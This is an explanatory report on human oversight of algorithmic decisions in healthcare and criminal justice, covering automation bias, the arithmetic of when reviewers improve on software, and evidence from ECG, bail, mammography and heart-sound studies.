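# Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decisions in Healthcare and Criminal Justice

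## What human review of automated recommendations is and how to judge it

Human oversight of an algorithmic decision, or human review, means that a person, called the reviewer, examines the output of software and can change or reject it, before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, insurers, police forces and courts use software that produces scores, diagnoses or proposed decisions about individual people, and they rely on a doctor, an officer or a judge to catch its mistakes. The software's output is called the automated recommendation, and a decision that departs from it is called an override.

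Family doctors in the Swedish region of Kronoberg routinely confirm or correct the diagnoses suggested by their ECG machines, which trace the heart's electrical activity. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) covers 988 tracings from 2016 on which the software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders, which doctors often treat with blood thinners. Experts read the tracings again and found 89 wrong diagnoses. Patient records showed what the doctor had concluded in 77 of those cases. Doctors had corrected the software in 41 and accepted its error in 36. Twelve patients began taking blood thinners they did not need.

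In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a bail hearing chooses between cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit with the court to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge may also receive the result of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment instrument, which is a tool that estimates the chance of a future event. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the arrestee will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then uses the scores to recommend cash bail or a signature bond, and the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

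The Swedish doctor can settle a doubt by examining the tracing more closely or asking a cardiologist. In the nine cases where a doctor asked a cardiologist, the error was found every time. The judge can't settle a doubt this way, because no available evidence shows what the arrestee will do next month.

### Software that decides and software that recommends

Both of these systems make recommendations, but other systems make the decisions themselves. In 2020 Ofqual, a British exams regulator, let an algorithm adjust school-leavers' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Review can also come after a decision has taken effect. Of the twelve Swedish patients on unnecessary drugs, five later received a correct diagnosis, either at a follow-up or from the regional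 service that supervises treatment with blood thinners.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses the Ofqual case in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Its definition of human oversight requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, and it considers review before the output takes effect the most important kind. This oversight concerns single cases, whereas institutional oversight checks the system as a whole through testing before purchase, approval and tracking of its error rate.

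The line between recommending and deciding can blur in practice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. Some scholars call such an arrangement "quasi-automation", and the EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were automated when staff rely on it heavily. However, frequent agreement with the tool doesn't establish that the Durham officers deferred to it, since they may have reached the same view on their own.

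### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Research on it began in aviation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) examined cockpits in which computers already planned routes and diagnosed faults. In a later experiment with pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the bias by the errors people make when they treat a computer's prompts as a shortcut and stop looking for information and thinking it through.

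It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as in the 36 uncorrected diagnoses in Kronoberg. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students doing a simulated flight task. Each student had to react to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an aid that alerted them to events and told them what to do, but it gave no alert for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted the instructions and the students knew the gauges were always accurate. Excessive faith in the aid does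 not explain this, since they guessed its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%.

Findings from students may not apply to pilots or doctors. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time, found a related problem, complacency, in both experts and novices. Their attention slackened when other tasks competed for it, and simple practice did not fix this.

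Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A reviewer who examines the evidence with care can still anchor on the software's answer. Where the answer is a number, researchers measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, sees the software's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make such estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Using a related statistical model, they found that the software's estimate counted for almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Giving sound, independent advice half the weight is reasonable, and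 the experts' accuracy improved overall. But giving bad advice the same weight can introduce errors, and experts abandoned a correct first estimate for a wrong one after seeing the AI's at a rate of about 7%.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule sound advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this under-reliance, and call accepting wrong advice over-reliance. Reducing one can increase the other. For example, if a hospital urges its doctors to be sceptical of the software, they will probably correct more of its errors but also overrule more of its correct diagnoses.

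### What to compare

Testing whether review works requires comparing the decisions of the human alone, the system alone and the two together. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a survey of research on risk scores in court, explains why no single comparison is enough. A tool may predict better than judges without improving their decisions when they use it as advice, and a very accurate recommendation changes little if judges routinely disregard it. Judges can also notice things the tool has no record of, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but they can be swayed by fatigue or an arrestee's manner.

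*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two possible standards for successful review, after an experiment in which doctors judged heart sounds with the help of a failing system. The first is that the human and system together do better than the system alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the human alone. The choice depends on the alternative to review. A hospital that could let the software run unsupervised needs the first standard, because otherwise it could be paying doctors for review that doesn't improve the results. A hospital whose doctors would otherwise work unaided needs the second. Where the law requires a human decision, the hospital can't run the software alone, but the first comparison still shows how much the requirement raises or lowers accuracy.

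Experiments so far suggest that human-AI pairs usually outperform humans alone but often fail to outperform the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects, mostly from older kinds of AI. The pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above humans alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone. They outperformed the human when the human was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 effects, the pairs scored 0.53 standard deviations above humans alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, they scored 0.35 below the better of the two. Results varied enormously between experiments,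 so these averages cannot predict what will happen in a particular clinic or court.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments put humans at a disadvantage because participants rarely get a chance to learn. Participants found out whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. In those studies, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, and in the rest they did slightly worse, though neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The objection is fair for laboratory work, but it is less reassuring about courts, where a judge may wait months to learn how a decision turned out, or never learn.

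### The arithmetic of a yes/no decision

Suppose that a decision has two possible answers and that the system gives the right one with probability *a*. The reviewer puts right a share *c* of the system's wrong outputs, the correction rate. The reviewer also changes a share *w* of its correct outputs to wrong ones, the wrongful override rate. The final decision is right in two situations: the system was right and the reviewer left it alone, or the system was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. Joint accuracy is therefore

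a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The system alone scores *a*. Subtract that, and review turns out to improve on the system only if

(1 − a)c > aw

The left side represents the errors the reviewer corrects, and the right side represents the correct answers the reviewer makes wrong. For example, a system with *a* = 0.9 gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer with *c* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.05 corrects 40 of those errors but makes 45 of the 900 correct answers wrong. Joint accuracy is 0.895, slightly below the system alone, even though the reviewer catches 40% of the errors and leaves 95% of the correct answers unchanged.

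Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 − *a*)*w* gives *c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*), which sets how much better a reviewer must be at correcting wrong recommendations than at spoiling right ones.

| System accuracy (*a*) | Errors per 1,000 cases | *c* must exceed *w* by a factor of | Highest *w* that a reviewer with *c* = 0.4 can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 400 | 1.5 | 26.7% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 9 | 4.4% |
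| 0.95 | 50 | 19 | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 99 | 0.4% |

More accurate systems are harder to improve through human review because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations they might wrongly change. At *a* = 0.99, even a perfect reviewer adds only one percentage point. Reviewers also find it especially hard to stay vigilant when a system has performed flawlessly so far, as Schlicker and colleagues note.

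Skitka's flight task provides all three quantities. Someone who always followed the aid would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, so *a* is 0.88. The students with the aid handled 83.03 of those 88 correctly, so *w* is about 0.06, and 5.64 of the other 12, so *c* is 0.47. Their total was 88.67, against 83.68 for the students without an aid. The experiment is famous for showing automation bias, but the students with the aid did clearly better than those without it, and better than the aid alone by less than one event in a hundred.

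The software was right on about 91% of the tracings in question, and the Swedish doctors corrected about 53% of its traced errors. They improved on the software only if they wrongly changed fewer than about 5% of its correct diagnoses. Nobody knows whether they did, because Lindow and colleagues opened patient records only where the software had been wrong. They also didn't look for tracings on which the software had missed a rhythm disorder altogether.

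Human review can meet the second standard while falling far short of the first. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues in which hospital residents read ECGs with and without a computer's diagnosis. When the computer was right, seeing its diagnosis raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. If those rates held with a computer that was right 90% of the time, the residents would score 66% with its help and 53% without it. They would meet the second standard because they did better with the computer than without it, but fail the first because they scored 24 points below the computer alone.

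The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If each error the reviewer catches would have done *k* times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces, the condition becomes k(1 − a)c > aw. In the worked example, review reduces total harm once *k* exceeds 1.125. A hospital can therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy, but it would need to show that the errors caught are the dangerous ones.

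### Why the agreement rate misleads

How often reviewers follow a system's recommendations does not, by itself, show how good their oversight is, though organisations often cite this rate as evidence that their staff think for themselves, and critics often cite it as evidence that they do not. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer who follows it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the reviewer overrides only wrong answers, but 33.3% if the reviewer overrides only correct ones.

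A high agreement rate narrows the range of possible accuracy but does not determine the exact figure. The reviewer in the worked example agrees with the system in 91.5% of cases and overrides it in the other 85 out of 1,000. Accuracy would have been 98.5% if all 85 overrides had been corrections and 81.5% if all had been mistakes.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) separates how often a person follows advice from how well the person tells good advice from bad. A reviewer who knows that the system errs in a tenth of cases could override a tenth of its outputs at random. The reviewer would then override a tenth of the correct outputs and a tenth of the wrong ones, so *c* and *w* would both be 0.1. Accuracy would drop from 0.9 for the system alone to 0.82 for the two together.

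Agreement is also poor evidence of influence. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 76% of cases when the judge saw it and about 70% when the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) infers reliance only from cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the advice, which requires recording that first judgement.

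Judging human review also requires knowing the right answer. In Kronoberg, experts could reread the tracings. Courts face the problem of selective labels, meaning that outcomes are visible only for some decisions. When a judge sets cash bail, nobody sees what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond. If the tool had recommended the signature bond, nobody can tell from the court's records whether the judge's override corrected an error or made one.

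## Mammography: radiologists shown wrong suggestions, and screening programmes that divide the reading

Breast cancer screening has a milder form of this problem. If a clinic recalls a woman for further tests, a biopsy can settle whether she has cancer. A woman who is cleared gets no further tests, but a cancer that the radiologists missed may be diagnosed before her next screening. Registries record these "interval cancers", so a screening programme can learn, about two years late, roughly how much it overlooked.

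### How radiologists read a mammogram

Screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, usually taking two views of each breast. A radiologist searches the images for suspicious specks of calcium or soft-tissue lumps, then clears the woman or recalls her. The programmes discussed here found cancer in only about five to seven of every 1,000 women.

Radiologists can record how suspicious a mammogram looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) classes categories 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as a grey zone, and 4 and 5 as suggestive of cancer.

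In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. The second reader is meant to find what the first overlooks. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. That is a small gain for twice the reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

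### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when software proposes the BI-RADS category. Sánchez (2026) describes the design in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

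| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Overall, if 28 of 40 suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column gives joint accuracy, calculated with the formula from the previous section. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70% on the 40 cases, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than the software, and only slightly. The correction rate, in the middle column, more than doubles from the least to the most experienced group, so experience helped radiologists recognise wrong suggestions. Experience did little to stop them overriding correct ones, as the wrongful override rate is 18–20% in every group.

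The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The radiologists also did no round without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They might have got some of those 12 mammograms wrong on their own, so the whole drop in accuracy can't be attributed to automation bias. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since categories 1 and 2 are both benign.

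In a more recent experiment, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten mammography readers interpret 60 cases without a commercial AI tool and then, six weeks later, with it. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). The missed cancers are omission errors. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images, which suggests that the readers searched them less closely.

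False alarms had the opposite effect. In the 14 normal cases where the tool had marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. One possible reason is that the tool attached a score to each mark, and a low score reassured readers about something they had already noticed. On one healthy woman's mammogram it showed scores of 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall her dropped from six to two.

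The conditions were again artificial, because two-thirds of the cases contained cancer and the tool had missed about a third of those cancers. But the risk that radiologists relax because the software has marked nothing is a serious concern for any programme that wants to use AI to save work.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers in Sweden tested such a programme in a trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, rather than a diagnosis for radiologists to approve. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

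Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist read the images first without the marks and then with them. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. Radiologists always made the final decision and could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting. The control group had ordinary double reading without AI, in which the second radiologist saw the first one's conclusion.

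Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds data on interval cancers, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the exact number of these cancers.

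| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Almost the same number of women in each group were recalled but turned out not to have cancer (772 and 765).

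The trial was designed to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met that standard. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it could easily be due to chance.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, yet the AI group has 65 more on record, because screening with AI found 76 more and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Apart from chance, those 65 are presumably a mixture of cancers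 that will be found later in the control group and cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Finding the harmless ones is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they don't need. As Sánchez notes, MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Somewhat reassuringly, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive.

Other studies suggest that how a programme uses the software matters a great deal. Roy, Sossavi and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled earlier studies and concluded that sorting examinations by risk consistently halves the workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second radiologist with software may merely move the work to the meetings that settle disagreements. In the live part of *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the software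 served as an extra reader. It found more cancers but raised the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

### Why this can work with readers who are easily misled

The radiologists in MASAI were presumably no less prone to automation bias than those in the laboratory, so much of the trial's success probably came from how it divided the work.

The score directed radiologists' attention to the examinations most likely to contain cancer. Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 80,000 women, half of whom were in the AI group. The 7% of that group's examinations that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers radiologists found, or one cancer per 14 examinations. The 76% that scored 1 to 7 contained six, or one per about 5,000 examinations.

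Removing the second reader from examinations with lower scores therefore misses few cancers. The meta-analysis figure of 0.44 per 1,000 implies that a second reader adds roughly 9% to the number of cancers found. Single readers found 36 cancers among the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, so a second reader might have found about three more. In total, readers detected 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group.

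Lång and colleagues also wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. This is sensible if the score is usually right. Deferring to the software in Dratsch's experiment meant being wrong in 30% of the test cases, but a radiologist in screening who clears a woman with a low score will almost always be right, even if they didn't look carefully.

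Some cancers will still receive low scores, and automation bias makes radiologists more likely to miss them. Suppose the Swedish radiologists detected 39% of the cancers with scores of 1 to 7, like the Nottingham readers when the tool had missed the cancer, and would have detected 71% without AI. The six they found would then imply about 15 cancers in total, about five of which they would have missed because of automation bias. That would be terrible for five women, but it is far smaller than the gain of 41. The Nottingham rates come from an unusual set of cases, so this estimate gives only a sense of scale.

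Where the software did mark suspicious areas, radiologists had already looked at the images without the marks. This is a mild version of cognitive forcing, because they already knew the risk score. Cognitive forcing means making reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation, or otherwise making them stop and think. Radiologists can also check a mark quickly by looking at the spot. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has improved detection in images more reliably than it has improved open-ended diagnosis, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

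However, radiologists who check a mark do not always rethink their assessment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. Some had changed a BI-RADS category because the software pointed to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the software.

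Finally, the researchers measured results across the whole programme, which matters because individual radiologists can't see whether the arrangement is working. Most radiologists in MASAI read at least 5,000 examinations a year. At the trial's detection rates, 5,000 examinations would yield about 25 cancers without AI and 32 with it, a difference that a radiologist could easily mistake for chance. The researchers compared tens of thousands of women, matched their records to a cancer registry and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to three per 1,000. The hospital also watched for a drop in the recall rate, which might have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

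A programme still needs this institutional oversight after the trial ends. Google's mammography software did well on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran the software at 12 screening sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate its threshold. In a programme like MASAI, a badly set threshold would send the wrong women's mammograms to a single radiologist, who would have no way of knowing about the error.

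### Whether radiologists catch the software's errors

In the MASAI trial, one or two radiologists with AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it. The trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme. It can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software, because no group had its mammograms read by the software alone.

Lång and colleagues argued that access to the scores and marks "did not seem to introduce a detrimental automation bias", because false positives had not increased. This is too generous, because false positives would reveal commission errors but not the omission error a radiologist makes by relaxing at a low score and missing a cancer. The later count of interval cancers is better evidence, and it is encouraging, but the total doesn't show which of those cancers a radiologist would have noticed had the score been higher.

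The trial gives one sign that radiologists did not simply obey the software. Among the first 80,000 women, the software put 490 in the highest-risk group. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. The analysis came too early to show how many of the other 301 later developed cancer, and therefore whether radiologists were right to clear them.

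The radiologists were also mostly experienced specialists at a single centre, using a system that was new to them. Lång and colleagues warned that good results could make radiologists rely on AI too much over time. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI in breast screening, according to Lund University.

A German study comes closer to measuring how radiologists respond when they disagree with the software. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal, so the researchers corrected for this statistically. After the correction, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, but this is weaker evidence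 than a randomised trial. Vara, the company that makes the software, was one of the institutions behind the study.

Its most useful feature here is what Vara calls a safety net. The radiologist reads the images first, and an alert appears only if they judge the examination normal and the software has rated it highly suspicious. Every accepted alert is therefore a change of mind, which can't be measured from an ordinary agreement rate. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected 1,156. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those rejections were mistakes.

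The study also shows what radiologists add when the software tags an examination as normal, as it did for 154,891 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women, finding 20 cancers and causing 1,885 false alarms. By the reasoning about unequal harms in the previous section, and leaving aside the cost of the radiologists' time, these recalls were worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, which many people would say it is.

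Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. A Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot then tested a similar approach in practice. Allegretto (2026) reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, workload fell by 63.6% and the detection rate rose by 15.2%, but recalls rose by 14.8%. Not having radiologists read the low-risk examinations did not prevent false alarms from the rest.

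Radiologists can also trust the software too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI system each read every examination, and any of the three could send it to a consensus discussion. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, report that the discussion led to a recall in 263 of 1,858 cases (14.2%) when one radiologist alone had flagged the mammogram, and in 86 of 1,886 (4.6%) when the AI alone had. Yet 19 of the 86 women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with nine of the 263 recalled after a radiologist's.

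The difference between those last two rates is partly due to selection, since the panels may have recalled only the most worrying of the AI's cases. But the two groups of flagged mammograms were almost the same size, and the AI's group produced twice as many confirmed cancers from a third as many recalls. The panels were probably too quick to dismiss the AI's flags. The number of cancers they missed as a result is unknown, because the recall figures don't show what later happened to the 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and whom the panels cleared.

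## Heart-sound classification: whether doctors notice that a system is failing

Software that has worked well for months can start to fail because of a technical fault, a change in the patients or a cyberattack. A hospital that relies on human review expects its doctors to notice. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by giving 48 German-speaking participants an AI system for judging heart sounds and deliberately making it fail.

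### A system that gets worse in four steps

Participants played doctors in a telemedicine service. Each listened to 40 heart recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal (a heart murmur, for example, would be abnormal). Each recording came with two graphs of the sound, and participants could replay the recording as often as they liked. The AI's recommendation was a single word, "normal" or "abnormal".

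The researchers told participants that the AI had scored 96% in earlier testing, but they had edited its output so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal, so guessing would score about 50%. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the graphs of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

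Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other 24 answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. Their first answers show how well people did unaided.

Joint accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed changes in the system.

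| Block | System alone | Human and system together, against the system alone | Human and system together, against the unaided human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Worse (81.45%) | No shortfall reported |
| 2 | 60% | Better | Worse |
| 3 | 50% | Better | Worse |
| 4 | 0% | Better (58.33%) | Worse |

In each block, review failed one of the two standards of success. While the system was working well, participants lowered its accuracy. The accuracy formula implies that they rejected at least 9.5% of its correct recommendations, and more if they caught its one error. Once the system was failing, they outperformed it, which was easy because it was right half the time or never. But they did worse than people working alone, so a hospital whose doctors could manage without the system would have done better to switch it off after the first block.

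Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so joint accuracy equals the correction rate. Participants corrected 58.33% of the errors, compared with about half expected from tossing a coin.

### Why answering first did not help

Making participants answer before they see the recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are meant to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

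These three obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions they would have avoided without AI. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, which is a problem for a safeguard that has to work for every reviewer.

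Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Forcing participants to answer before they saw the recommendation also did not help with heart sounds. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. That gap has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so it is weak evidence that forcing lowered accuracy. Across all four blocks, the two groups performed about equally well.

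The participants who answered first had already classified each heart sound themselves before seeing the system's answer. In the last block, the system was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with it was right. These participants' unaided accuracy showed no clear decline over the experiment, but their final answers were worse than their first ones because in some cases they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

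Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers had dropped by the third block, although the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block.

A doctor who disagrees with the system could reasonably doubt their own judgment. Suppose a doctor working alone judges 75% of recordings correctly, believes the system is 96% accurate, and makes errors unrelated to the system's. The doctor would expect the system to be right and themselves wrong in 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of recordings, and the reverse in 0.04 × 0.75 = 3%. The doctor should therefore expect the system to be right in eight out of nine disagreements. But if the system's true accuracy has fallen to 50%, the doctor is right in three out of four.

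The same doctor would disagree with the system about three times in the first block, four or five times in the second, five in the third and seven or eight in the last. A doctor could take that increase to mean that the system was failing, that the recordings were getting harder or that the doctor was getting tired. The procedure included no feedback on the right answers, so participants had little to help them choose between these explanations. Answering first makes disagreements easier to notice, but only eight of the 24 participants who did so reported a decline when asked, compared with ten of the other 24.

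Checking the system's answer also took as much work as doing the task. *AI Watchdog* cites five earlier studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A radiologist can look at the spot that mammography software has marked, but a doctor who is told only that a heart recording is "abnormal" has to check the whole recording.

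The experiment is a limited guide to what happens in hospitals. Of the participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience made no detectable difference, but with so few experienced physicians, the experiment could easily have missed one. Participants also couldn't examine the patient or see other test results, which might have exposed the errors.

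The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, although the steady unaided accuracy suggests it was not the main cause. The mismatched graphs make the last block harder to interpret, because they may have confused participants instead of alerting them. The researchers cannot separate the effect of the graphs from that of the wrong recommendations. Few real systems would go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. A smaller or intermittent fault would probably be harder to notice, especially for a doctor who is short of time.

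### Physicians who could see the outcomes

Doctors might catch a faulty system if they found out what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

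The labels did not predict whether the drug worked. It worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and had no effect on either group in the second. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
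| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug to far more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and came to believe that it worked better for those patients. In the second experiment they also failed to discover that the drug was useless. Only the first experiment measured how reliable physicians considered the AI, and these judgments did not predict how they treated patients.

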